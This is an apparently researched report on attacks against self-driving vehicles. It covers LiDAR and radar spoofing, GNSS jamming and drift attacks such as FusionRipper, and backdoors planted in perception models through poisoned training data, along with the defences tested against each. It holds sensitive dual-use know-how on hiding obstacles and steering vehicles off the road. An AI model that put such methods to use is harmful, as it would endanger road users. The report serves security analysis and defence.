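The researchers tested the method on a VLP-16 LiDAR sensor and could remove all points from a slice of the scene about 45 degrees wide. Detection software often missed an object before all of its points had disappeared. When the researchers applied the effect to recorded street scenes, hiding every point on a pedestrian required clearing 8 degrees, but Apollo's detector missed the pedestrian with only 3 degrees cleared.

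Outdoors, the attack worked at up to 10 metres, though it weakened with distance and in daylight. To test a moving target, the team drove a car carrying the LiDAR towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. Most failures came from imprecise aiming.

The evidence that this would cause a crash came from simulation. A simulated vehicle running Apollo, with a top speed of 32 km/h, collided with obstacles even when the attack hid them for only 40% of the journey. An obstacle may reappear too late for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance at which the obstacle must reappear. The simulation assumed that the attack removed every point in its target area, which it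 did not achieve in tests with the real car.

### Do newer LiDARs resist these attacks?

Nearly all of this evidence came from one LiDAR model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models, three from an older generation and six newer, and found the threat greater in some respects than the earlier evidence suggested and smaller in others.

They first built a better attack device. Against the VLP-16, it placed more than 6,000 false points across 80 degrees, at distances up to 10 metres, and it worked as well in daylight as indoors. The limits Cao and colleagues had measured were therefore due in large part to their equipment. With 6,000 points, an attacker can imitate a whole nearby car and no longer has to find a weakness in the detector.

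However, the researchers found such precise imitation feasible only for the VLP-16. Another older model fired two pulses at once, so false points always appeared in pairs at the same distance. The newer models had features designed to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and these also obstructed attackers.

Five of the newer LiDARs varied the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker could not predict the next pulse and place a false point accurately. If the LiDAR fires 10 nanoseconds earlier or later than expected, the point is off by 1.5 metres, which is enough to break up the outline of a car. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, used coded pulses. It appeared to send its pulses in pairs and to accept a return only if the gap between the two was right.

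Both features also defeat the removal attack by Cao and colleagues, which depends on predicting the sensor's timing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues therefore developed a cruder method, high-frequency removal. The attacker floods the LiDAR with pulses more frequent than the sensor's own, so at least one is likely to fall within each listening period. This moves the object's real points to random distances, leaving only scattered noise. In an outdoor test, Apollo's model failed to detect five real cars for more than ten seconds.

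The researchers measured how well each feature worked by applying their sensor measurements to detection models and a driving simulator.

| Countermeasure | Creation attacks | Hiding attacks (high-frequency removal) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pulse timing | Success fell from 80–100% to an average of 16–34% on five detectors trained on the same data | Success against detectors fell by 35% on average, but simulated crashes continued | Little effect on speed, none on range |
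| Coded pulses, as on the XT32 | Success fell by about 3% on average | Success against detectors fell by 63% on average, and no simulated crashes occurred | Shorter range, and a risk to eyes if the maker adds more pulses |

Coded pulses worked far better against attacks that hide real objects than against attacks that create false ones, because some of the attacker's pulses match the code by chance. On the XT32, this affected about 100 points. A nearby car that loses 100 points still has enough left for the software to detect it, but 100 false points may be enough for the software to report a car that does not exist.

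In the simulation, a vehicle approached a stationary car at 40 km/h, ten times for each setting. With either of the two older LiDARs or a newer one with random timing, the vehicle crashed every time if the attack began 18 metres or more from the car. An attack that began at 10 metres almost never worked. The vehicle had a clear view of the car until the attack started, so its software evidently did not keep an obstacle in memory once it was no longer detected. Most of the production cars in the previous section kept traffic signs in memory, and a vehicle that did the same for obstacles might be harder to deceive.

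The detector's training mattered as much as the sensor. Random timing cut the success rate of creation attacks to 10% or 16% for models trained on data from Apollo or from the robotaxi company Waymo. For the same kind of model trained on two other datasets, the attacks still succeeded 90% and 100% of the time. Those two models would report a car from only ten points, which made them easy to deceive with false points but made real cars harder to hide from them. Training a detector therefore involves the same trade-off as Uber's braking delay, between stopping for false obstacles and hitting real ones.

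Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend random timing for all future LiDARs, with as much variation as possible. Their figures support random timing better than they support maximizing the variation, because more variation did not reliably give more protection. For one detector, attacks that create false objects succeeded 2% of the time with the smallest variation they measured and 60% with the largest. The sensors also distributed the variation differently, so the amount alone may not explain the gap.

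Stronger codes would make chance matches rarer, but they need more pulses for each measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total power, so each pulse has to be weaker, and with *N* pulses the range shrinks by a factor of roughly the square root of *N*. A LiDAR that detects objects at 200 metres with one pulse would reach only about 100 metres with four. An enemy firing a laser at the vehicle may not follow the eye-safety limit.

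The study could not cover the private LiDARs on Waymo's robotaxis, or sensors that use longer infrared wavelengths. The attack affected only 28 points on the Ouster OS1-32, one of the study's lowest figures, but this is weak evidence that the sensor is secure because the researchers lacked a laser that matched its unusual wavelength. A state would have less trouble obtaining one.

### Hitting a moving vehicle

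A laser attack on a vehicle in traffic has to keep the beam on a sensor a few centimetres across for several seconds. At 100 metres, a one-degree aiming error puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether an attacker could do this at normal driving speeds.

Their survey of earlier physical tests found none at a range of more than 15 metres. The fastest approaching target in those tests was Cao and colleagues' car, at 5 km/h. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes another attack, PLA-LiDAR, as able to inject points with the right shape and position to hide or create objects. But in the PLA-LiDAR test, the attacker aimed by hand while driving alongside the victim at a similar speed, so the target stayed almost still relative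 to the attacker.

Finding the sensor was one of the main obstacles. Software that searched ordinary camera images for the LiDAR worked only up to about 5 metres, because the sensor looked too small beyond that. The researchers instead located it by the infrared light it emits, which worked at 100 metres or more with every type of LiDAR they tried. A vehicle that relies on LiDAR therefore reveals the sensor's position unless it switches the sensor off.

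The system tracked a vehicle approaching at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give as the braking distance at that speed. The vehicle takes just over five seconds to go from 110 metres away to 20. The team also injected more than 1,000 false points at the same speed, using a method that works only on older LiDARs.

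The researchers then adapted the removal attack to coded pulses. An attacker who knows when the LiDAR will scan in their direction can concentrate their pulses on those moments, so many more match the code by chance. Against three commercial LiDARs, this removed over 96% of the points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. Coded pulses had prevented every crash in the earlier simulation, but they failed against this adaptive attack, which was designed with knowledge of the defence. An army could learn the scanning pattern from a captured LiDAR.

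On the road, the adapted attack was completely successful only until the vehicle was 40 metres from the obstacle, which is twice the stated braking distance. If the obstacle reappeared at that point and the software took a second to respond, the vehicle would travel about 17 metres before braking and could still just stop before hitting it.

The tests at 60 km/h measured how the attack changed what the LiDAR detected. In a separate crash test, a vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system, failed to detect a mock car and drove into it. Sato and colleagues ran that test at 5 km/h, at night on a private road, with an older LiDAR that had neither random timing nor coded pulses. The study is strong evidence that an attacker can hit a fast vehicle's sensor from far away and that losing LiDAR data can cause a crash, but it did not show both at once on a vehicle with a modern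 sensor.

The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the road was straight and flat and the attacker knew the LiDAR's height. On a cratered track the sensor would pitch and sway, and trees, smoke or other vehicles could block the beam. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aiming, close timing and continuous contact. High-frequency removal doesn't need close timing, so it is limited more by aiming and contact.

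Creating a false object right in front of a vehicle remains harder than hiding a real one. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that false objects within 5 metres are difficult to produce against modern LiDARs and robust detectors. They consider it more practical to create a moving false object farther away. If that object appears to be heading into the vehicle's path, the prediction software may predict a collision and cause the vehicle to brake.

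### Objects shaped to be missed

An attacker can also fool the detection model with a solid object. The laser pulses reflect from it normally and the distances are correct, but the object's shape produces a pattern of points that the model does not classify as an obstacle. Random timing and coded pulses do not prevent this, because every return is genuine.

In one experiment, an object on the roof of a car hid the whole car from LiDAR detection 80% of the time, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). Other researchers have placed such objects on the road itself. The method would suit an attacker who wants an approaching vehicle to hit a parked one.

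Objects shaped to deceive LiDAR perception have practical weaknesses, however. Cao and colleagues note that they have to be made with extreme accuracy. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* adds that they affect only a small area and depend on the design of the target model. Distance is another likely limit, since fewer pulses land on a more distant object. The traffic cone in Cao and colleagues' tests returned about 120 points at 2 metres and 70 at 4 metres. A shape that depends on fine detail may have little effect until the vehicle is close, and the software may have detected the obstacle by then.

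### Other ways to corrupt LiDAR data

Many vehicles also work out their position by matching LiDAR readings to a map, as the Uber test car did, and false points can disturb the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable this matching is to spoofing and used it to guide an attack. The paper claims the first real-world spoofing of a LiDAR-equipped robot's positioning over a long journey.

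Such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where the LiDAR has many distinctive surfaces to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved their success there by changing the false points over time in a coordinated way. If detailed surroundings protect a vehicle, open country and flattened streets would offer less protection. The paper also reports that checking the LiDAR against the vehicle's inertial sensors, which a laser does not affect, accurately detected the attack and greatly reduced the resulting position error.

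Radio interference can reach a LiDAR's electronics directly, much as it can a camera's. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that interference could disturb the circuit that receives the laser light, the parts that steer the beam, and the sensors that monitor the unit, even in LiDARs that had passed strict compatibility tests. An attack on the beam steering would not have to imitate a laser pulse, so a pulse code might not stop it.

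Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that software could recognise high-frequency removal attacks by the random scatter they leave, which rarely occurs naturally. Detecting an attack does not restore the missing data, however, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the scattered points contain too little information to recover the scene. It proposes keeping the full record of the light the sensor receives after each pulse, instead of reducing it to a single distance, and using a neural network to find the real reflection in that record.

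### How radar measures distance and speed

Vehicle radars send out radio waves and typically measure distances of up to 200 metres, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* by Chi, Msahli and colleagues. Most transmit continuously rather than in separate pulses, repeatedly sweeping the signal's frequency upwards. Each sweep is called a chirp.

By the time a reflection returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The radar mixes the two signals, as Khan and colleagues explain, to produce a beat signal. Its frequency *f<sub>b</sub>* equals the difference between them, and it grows with distance. If the chirp rises at a rate *S*, the distance *R* is:

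$$R = \frac{c \, f_b}{2S}$$

Suppose the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond. A beat frequency of 5 megahertz means that the reflection took half a microsecond to return, so the object is 75 metres away.

Speed comes from comparing successive chirps. If an object moves slightly between them, the returning wave arrives at a different point in its cycle. With a wavelength *λ* and a time *T* between chirps, a phase change of *Δφ* gives the speed towards or away from the radar:

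$$v = \frac{\lambda \, \Delta\varphi}{4\pi T}$$

Long-range vehicle radars use 77 gigahertz waves, which are about 4 millimetres long. An object approaching at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre in 50 microseconds, which shortens the wave's round trip by a millimetre. The radar can easily measure this shift of about a quarter of a cycle.

### False radar returns

Like a basic LiDAR, a radar can accept a false return because a signal with the right form looks like a reflection. To make a false object appear at a chosen distance and speed, an attacker has to imitate the radar's chirp with the right delay and phase. Most early demonstrations assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's settings.

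MadRadar, a system presented at NDSS in 2024, estimates a radar's settings from its transmissions during the attack. A physical prototype added false objects, hid real ones and shifted the apparent position of others. Earlier radar attacks had mostly added false objects, so hiding real ones was an important advance. Keeping a radar's settings secret offers little protection if an attacker can measure them within moments of receiving its signal.

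A radar can make this harder by changing its chirps unpredictably, and faster than the attacker can measure the new settings and respond. If the attacker's chirp rises at a different rate from the radar's, the difference between the two frequencies keeps changing, and the false return spreads out instead of forming a clear peak. An attacker who copies and delays the radar's signal does not need to know the settings, but the false object then appears farther away than the attacker, as in the first LiDAR attack.

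Varying a radar's chirps can prevent an attacker from creating a convincing false object, but the attacker's mismatched signal still adds noise. This noise can jam the radar by hiding weak reflections, such as those from a pedestrian.

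## What happens when satellite positioning is jammed or faked?

A self-driving vehicle needs to know its position to follow a route, and most designs rely partly on satellite positioning (GNSS) for this. Armies already interfere with GNSS across whole regions, mainly to throw drones and missiles off course, and robotaxis in the Gulf had to operate amid such interference in 2026. A vehicle with other sensors can usually reject a position that is suddenly wrong by kilometres. An error that grows slowly is harder to detect, though the evidence for such attacks comes from recorded drives and simulation.

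### Why satellite signals are easy to overpower

A GNSS receiver only listens. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. The receiver's clock is inexact, so it has to solve for the clock's error *b* as well as its own position **x**. For a satellite at position **s**<sub>i</sub>, the measured distance is:

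$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b$$

A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A signal that arrives just one microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres farther away.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. The signal from a transmitter 20 kilometres away would therefore arrive a million times stronger than one from a satellite of the same power, unless hills or buildings blocked it. Dawn's *Ships on land and cars in the sea* (2026) describes blocking satellite signals with a stronger local one as relatively simple.

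A jammed receiver usually stops reporting a position, so the vehicle's software can detect the failure. A spoofed receiver locks onto the stronger false signals and keeps reporting positions as normal. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) attributes this weakness to the lack of authentication in civilian GPS, which left receivers unable to check who had sent a signal. The paper lists earlier demonstrations of spoofing against phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars.

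### How a vehicle combines its sources of position

A self-driving car has to know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane, and no single source provides this all the time. Satellite positioning (GNSS) can be that accurate with corrections from ground stations, but buildings reflect its signals and the atmosphere delays them. Errors from inertial sensors build up over time, and wheel sensors, which measure distance by counting rotations, are wrong when the wheels slip. Matching LiDAR scans to a map is very accurate unless rain, fog or changes to the street make the scan differ from the map.

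According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, ground robots get a rough position from GNSS or a map and track their movement with wheel sensors and an inertial unit. Many add visual or LiDAR odometry, which estimates movement by comparing successive images or scans and needs no stored map.

The usual way to merge these sources is a Kalman filter. It keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position and of how uncertain that estimate is. Inertial data move the estimate forward between position fixes, and the uncertainty grows. When a new fix arrives, the filter shifts the estimate towards it. In one dimension, with an estimate *x* of variance *P* (the square of its typical error) and a measurement *z* of variance *R*, the update is:

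$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

Before the update, an outlier test compares the measurement with the estimate. A common version rejects the measurement if:

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.84$$

If the filter estimates its uncertainties accurately, this test accepts about 95% of genuine measurements. A false position 10 kilometres away fails by a wide margin, and the vehicle continues navigating with its other sensors.

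The test can miss a slow drift because it compares each measurement with the current estimate, which may already be wrong. A slightly false reading shifts the estimate a little, so the next reading can be slightly further off and still pass. LiDAR normally stops the error from building up. In Baidu's Apollo software, it supplies five positions for every GNSS reading, and each one pulls the estimate back.

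A false reading can do more harm when the filter's estimate is less certain, because the test then accepts readings further from the estimate and the filter gives them more weight. Suppose GNSS readings have a typical error of 10 centimetres. If the estimate has a typical error of 2 centimetres, the test rejects any reading more than 20 centimetres away, and a reading at that limit shifts the estimate by less than a centimetre. If the estimate's typical error grows to 30 centimetres, the limit rises to 62 centimetres, and a reading at that limit shifts the estimate by 56 centimetres.

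### FusionRipper

Before 2020, engineers generally expected sensor fusion to defeat GNSS spoofing. Shen, Won and colleagues tested this on Apollo's positioning software, which Baidu's engineers had reported to be accurate to about 5 centimetres.

Researchers first looked for the worst that ten consecutive false GNSS readings could do at different points in a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of cases, sensor fusion kept even the most damaging sequence from shifting the car's estimated position by 0.9 metres, roughly what it takes to put a car off a local road. With synthetic data that contained no sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres.

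However, in 14% of cases the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. The estimate had moved so far that the outlier test began to reject the LiDAR positions, which were correct. The researchers call this the take-over effect. It was most strongly associated with periods when the filter and the LiDAR matching both gave high uncertainty estimates. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect algorithms are enough to cause such periods.

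An attacker cannot directly observe when the car's positioning filter is uncertain. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker therefore follows the car, introduces a small constant error into its satellite position and watches how it moves in its lane. Unusual drift suggests that the filter has become uncertain, and the attacker then makes the error grow. The car steers in the opposite direction to the false shift, going left if its software places it too far right. Apollo's obstacle detection did not prevent this because only the positioning software checked whether the car was on the road.

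The researchers tested the attack on the recorded drive from Sunnyvale and five others from a public dataset called KAIST Complex Urban. Each attack could last up to two minutes.

| Test | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each drive, lowest result of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings chosen on other drives by the same car, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
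| Sunnyvale drive, with the effect of the car's steering added | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Sunnyvale drive, random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The first row uses the settings that worked best on each drive, which an attacker could not know in advance. The second row is a better guide to what an attacker could expect after practising on a vehicle of the same model.

FusionRipper also succeeded every time against two filters designed for general robotics. That is weak evidence about production cars, because those filters were so unstable that random false positions usually defeated them too.

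In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the attack made a car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The team never spoofed a real car, citing cost and legal restrictions. They also assumed that an attacker driving behind the target could measure its position to within a few centimetres, which nobody had tested. When the measurement errors were three times larger than expected, the average success rate fell to 84% for forcing the car off the road and 74% for forcing it into the opposite lane. An attacker could plausibly follow a robotaxi through city traffic, but an unknown car following a military convoy would attract attention.

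Vehicles that rely only on GNSS and an inertial unit, as some uncrewed ground vehicles do, have less protection. When researchers removed LiDAR from Apollo's filter, the error grew exponentially even in the noise-free data.

### Checking the position against the lane

FusionRipper has to move the car sideways, and a camera can detect that without knowing where the car is on a map. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used this in a defence called LD³. LD³ compares the camera's measurement of the car's position in the lane with the position from the fusion filter. If the two differ too much, the car stops in its lane. While it slows down, the software gives less weight to whichever source is pushing the car sideways more aggressively.

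LD³ detected every attack in recorded sensor data and raised no false alarms. The researchers also tested it on a car-sized driverless chassis running Apollo and Autoware. With LD³ on, the chassis stopped in the middle of its lane, but without it the chassis crossed the lane boundary and the researchers had to stop it by hand. An earlier type of defence, which predicts a vehicle's movement from its control commands, works well on drones but did little better than guessing on cars.

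The team then tried an adaptive attack that stayed below LD³'s alarm level, but it could not push the car far enough to reach the attacker's goals. LD³ also stopped the car safely during a separate attack on lane detection. The researchers did not test simultaneous attacks on positioning and lane detection because they considered them too difficult at the time. That assumption is less safe when the attacker is an army that can prepare a stretch of road in advance.

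Stopping the car also gives some attackers what they want. Shen, Won and colleagues had already pointed out that even perfect detection could leave a car stationary in the middle of a motorway, unable to locate the hard shoulder. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, use a similar lane check, but after detecting an attack they try to keep the vehicle's position estimate accurate by combining data from several other sources. On a supply route, this would be more useful than stopping, but they tested it only in a simulator and on a public dataset.

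### Robotaxis in the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a day, ships' navigation systems were placing them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, according to *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships on that first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 655 by 3 March, so the two firms evidently counted differently. Lloyd's also found that daily incidents had nearly doubled, from 350 to 672, by 2 March.

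Interference affected road users too. Dawn describes a driver in Dubai whose map sent her along "weird roads" until she returned to a main road and followed the signs. A delivery driver said 10-to-15-minute trips could take 30 minutes. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, thought the interference was probably meant to defeat Iranian drones and missiles. By then, the United Arab Emirates had reported more than 1,500 drones aimed at it. Iran also had its own electronic warfare.

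WeRide, a Chinese company with about 150 robotaxis in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, suspended its Dubai service on 1 March. Reuters reported on 3 March that its services in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were continuing. WeRide moved its Dubai cars into indoor car parks, and its staff stayed at home to reduce the risk from attacks and falling debris (Huang, 2026, *China’s Top Three Robotaxi Firms Halt Some Middle East Services*). Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, paused testing across the UAE but kept carrying passengers in Abu Dhabi. Pony.ai, also Chinese, stopped its road tests in Dubai and Doha but resumed those in Doha on 2 March.

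Both reports attribute the suspensions to the escalating conflict, and neither mentions satellite interference as a cause. The timing does not point to interference either, because drivers in Dubai still had GPS trouble on 9 March, after WeRide's whole fleet there had returned to service. Wallstreetcn's *After enduring the Middle East conflict, WERIDE-W's Robotaxi in Dubai has resumed* (2026) reported that the fleet was back by 6 March.

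Another company, Autogo, began commercial operations on Yas Island on 13 March, during the disruption. A director at K2, the Abu Dhabi technology company that Autogo is part of, told The National that the cars continuously compare GPS with cameras, LiDAR and other sensors, discard a false signal and continue on the remaining sensors. The company gave no measurements to support this claim. The newspaper's reporter took one ride, during which the safety officer aboard never touched the steering wheel. Staff in a command centre could also override the car's decisions.

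The claim is plausible for interference that makes ships appear to be at airports, because an ordinary outlier test should reject such a large error. It does not cover a slow drift in the reported position. Baidu makes the software that FusionRipper defeated and also runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, but its robotaxis in 2026 may not have used the same filter.

The suspended services resumed and expanded. On 30 March, WAM's *RTA launches commercial operations involving autonomous taxis* (2026) announced commercial service by WeRide and Apollo Go in two districts of Dubai, with 100 vehicles in the first phase. WeRide began charging for rides there the next day with no operator aboard, after a supervised trial that started in December (WeRide, 2026). Semafor's *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (2026) reported a new driverless route in Riyadh and concluded that the conflict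 had slowed the industry but not stopped it. *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai* (Cabral, 2026) reported that Apollo Go joined Uber's service in the city in August.

Satellite interference remained a problem during the expansion. At the end of July, *GPS-Störungen* (Sadek and Bänsch, 2026) still described a growing danger to sailors and pilots. In December, *No direction home* (Combs, 2026) reported that navigation problems had increased sharply in recent years.

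Robotaxis can evidently run commercially in a region with heavy wartime GNSS interference, but this is weak evidence that they could withstand an attack. The interference was apparently aimed at drones and missiles, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tailored a signal to a particular car. Safety officers and remote staff could also have corrected errors that passengers never noticed.

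### Remedies, and how they fare among ruins

Signal authentication adds a cryptographic signature that an attacker cannot forge. Shen, Won and colleagues noted in 2020 that this would prevent outright fabrication but would require changes to satellites and receivers. Europe's Galileo system has since added authentication to its open signal. A replay attack can still work, because the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with valid signatures. The receiver then calculates the position of the antenna that made the recording. Authentication also does not help against jamming. Its one clear advantage on a battlefield is that it does not depend on roads or buildings.

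A receiver with several antennas can measure the direction signals come from. This lets it detect a single spoofer, whose signals all come from one direction, whereas genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky. The receiver can also reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer, but only in a limited number of directions at once. Shen, Won and colleagues warn that more advanced spoofers can get around some of these checks. Destroyed buildings should not harm this method and may help it slightly, since fewer tall walls would block or reflect satellite signals.

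Destruction disrupts map matching most. Shen, Luo and colleagues note that an outdated map can severely degrade LiDAR positioning, and shelling can make a map outdated overnight. The damage also makes spoofing easier, because LiDAR positions become less certain when the scan no longer fits the map. The filter then gives GNSS more weight, which makes the conditions for the take-over effect more likely. A car on a ruined street may therefore be most exposed to a false satellite signal when it depends most on GNSS. An army could survey the route again, but further shelling would make the new map outdated too.

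Lane checks have a similar weakness because they need visible markings. This hardly mattered in the data that Shen, Luo and colleagues examined, where only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without markings. But rubble or dust could hide the markings along most of a route.

Navigation without satellites avoids both jamming and spoofing, but the error grows. If an inertial unit's acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the position error after time *t* is:

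$$e = \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the calculated position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Wheel sensors slow this growth by measuring distance directly, but a heading error of one degree still puts the vehicle 17 metres to one side after a kilometre. Mud and loose rubble make the wheels slip, which adds to the error.

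Visual and LiDAR odometry should work better than map matching among ruins, because they compare the scene with how it looked a moment earlier. Rubble may provide many distinct surfaces to track. Smoke, dust and flat open ground are more of a problem. Position error also still accumulates unless the vehicle recognises a place with a known position.

How much position error a vehicle can tolerate depends on the vehicle and its route. An error of less than half a metre can take a robotaxi out of its lane. An uncrewed ground vehicle crossing open country may tolerate an error of several metres if it can still detect nearby obstacles, so it could go much longer without a satellite fix. On a narrow lane cleared through a minefield, it would need to be about as accurate as the robotaxi.

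## Can an attack begin in the training data or in messages from other vehicles?

The attacks described so far give false input to a vehicle whose software works as its makers intended. An attacker can also tamper with a model's training, perhaps years before the vehicle is used, or mislead the vehicle through data shared by other vehicles. The physical evidence is stronger for tampering with training, because a tampered model has driven a real vehicle out of its lane, whereas tests of false shared data have mostly used simulated or recorded scenes.

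### How a backdoor gets into a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that a particular trigger switches on. An attacker usually plants one by poisoning the training data, which means adding the trigger to a small share of the images and pairing those images with a wrong answer. Training then looks for parameters *θ* that make this total small:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} J(\theta,\, x,\, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} J(\theta,\, T(x),\, y^{*})$$

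As before, *J* is large when the model's output differs from the answer it was given. *T*(*x*) is an image with the trigger added, and *y*\* is the answer the attacker wants. A large network can usually satisfy both parts. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the tests measure only the first part and the model passes.

Developers also build on other organisations' pretrained models, which may already contain a backdoor. An attacker who breaks into the training servers or the update system could replace a clean model with a tampered one, which would reach every vehicle that installed the update.

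An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model in advance so that an ordinary object can trigger it, whereas an adversarial patch has to exploit a weakness the model already has.

### Backdoors in lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that made lane-detection models misjudge a lane's direction when an unusual arrangement of traffic cones was in view. Poisoning less than 3% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed about 96% of the time on a public dataset. The attacker did not need to know what kind of model the developer would train. The researchers assumed that the attacker supplied or labelled the data, which developers often pay outside companies to do.

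A developer who checked the labels might notice the wrong ones, so the researchers also found a way to hide them. Developers normally shrink images before training. The researchers altered some images so that they looked normal and correctly labelled at full size, but became a different road scene containing the trigger when shrunk. Checking the images after resizing should expose this.

The team tested the attack on a Baidu Apollo development car and another driverless vehicle. The tampered model made a vehicle cross its lane and hit a roadside bush.

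A later study had less success with real objects. For *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 100 photographs of trigger cones on closed roads by day and night. The attack's success rate was 57%, compared with 74% on the dataset, and fell to between 45% and 49% when they edited the photographs to add rain, blur or obstructions. This rate is based on how many points on the lane lines moved to where the attacker wanted them, not on how often a car would leave its lane. The attacker also needed more than in Han and colleagues' study, including knowledge of the model and the ability to poison 10% of the data.

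### VillainNet

A backdoor is harder to find if it exists in only one of a model's many configurations. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on super networks, which contain a huge number of smaller networks that share one set of parameters. The software switches between these subnetworks as conditions change. For example, a car could use an accurate but slow subnetwork while driving slowly through a storm, then a faster one in clear weather. Training a super network can take more than a thousand hours of processor time, so organisations often share pretrained ones.

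Because the subnetworks share parameters, an ordinary backdoor spreads to nearly all of them. When the researchers planted one, they detected it in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled. VillainNet instead trains the backdoor into a chosen subnetwork while training the others to ignore the trigger. An attacker who knows how the vehicle selects subnetworks could therefore make the backdoor work only in stormy weather, for example.

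Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced a 99% success rate once the backdoor is active, which is close to the best result. For traffic signs, success ranged from 75% to 99.6%, depending on the network and the chosen subnetwork. The team triggered the backdoor by adding a coloured square to images and did not test the attack on a vehicle.

The university also reported that checking for VillainNet takes 66 times the computing effort. If a share *φ* of subnetworks reveals the backdoor, a tester who picks them at random needs this many attempts on average:

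$$N = \frac{1}{\varphi}$$

The team tried 12 versions of the attack. Depending on the version, between 4 and 67 of every 1,000 subnetworks revealed the backdoor, so a tester would need between 15 and 250 attempts on average to find it. The average across all versions was 66 attempts, but half of the versions needed fewer than 30. If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the backdoor, a tester would need about 200 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

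Georgia Tech's announcement calls this much testing infeasible, which seems too strong for a large manufacturer if each test takes few resources. A manufacturer also knows which subnetworks its vehicles use and could test those first. But the researchers measured detectability with their own trigger, and a real tester would not know what to look for.

### Checking the data and the model

Data provenance, a record of who collected, labelled and changed each image, can show that someone altered a file later, but not that the original label was right. Having someone else independently relabel a random sample can help find wrong labels. If 3% of the images are mislabelled, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Relabelling would not catch the images that change when resized, because their labels look correct. If the developer does discover bad data, the provenance record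 makes it possible to remove everything that came from the suspect supplier and train the model again.

Inspecting the finished model is less dependable. One established method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a trigger for each class that a model can output. A lane detector outputs lines instead of classes, so the method does not carry over directly. Liao, Cao and colleagues tried more general remedies on their own backdoor:

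| Remedy | Attack success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| More training on clean data | 63.7% | Not reported |
| Removing 50 of 512 neurons in one layer | 73.7% | Not reported |
| Removing 400 of 512 neurons in that layer | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The same model without a backdoor had an accuracy of 75.0%, so a normal test would have shown little difference. The researchers also used a vision-language model to check the poisoned images for anything odd. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud, another trigger.

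### Why a state might use suppliers

In peacetime, a state can own, pressure or infiltrate companies that collect driving data, label it or supply models, then wait for a conflict. The person who places the trigger needs no transmitter or technical skill, and the same object may work on every vehicle that runs the model. Ordinary attacks on an unfamiliar model are less reliable. In the tests on production cars described earlier, only two of 30 combinations worked.

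Waiting also has disadvantages. The developer may replace the data or the model before the war begins, and a state has to obtain and test a current vehicle to learn whether its backdoor survived. If the developer discovers the backdoor, the state may also lose its access to the supplier.

### The US rule on Chinese and Russian vehicle technology

The United States restricts some of these suppliers. On 14 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on connected vehicles with links to China or Russia. The rule covers the hardware and software that let a vehicle communicate with the outside world, and the software that lets it drive itself.

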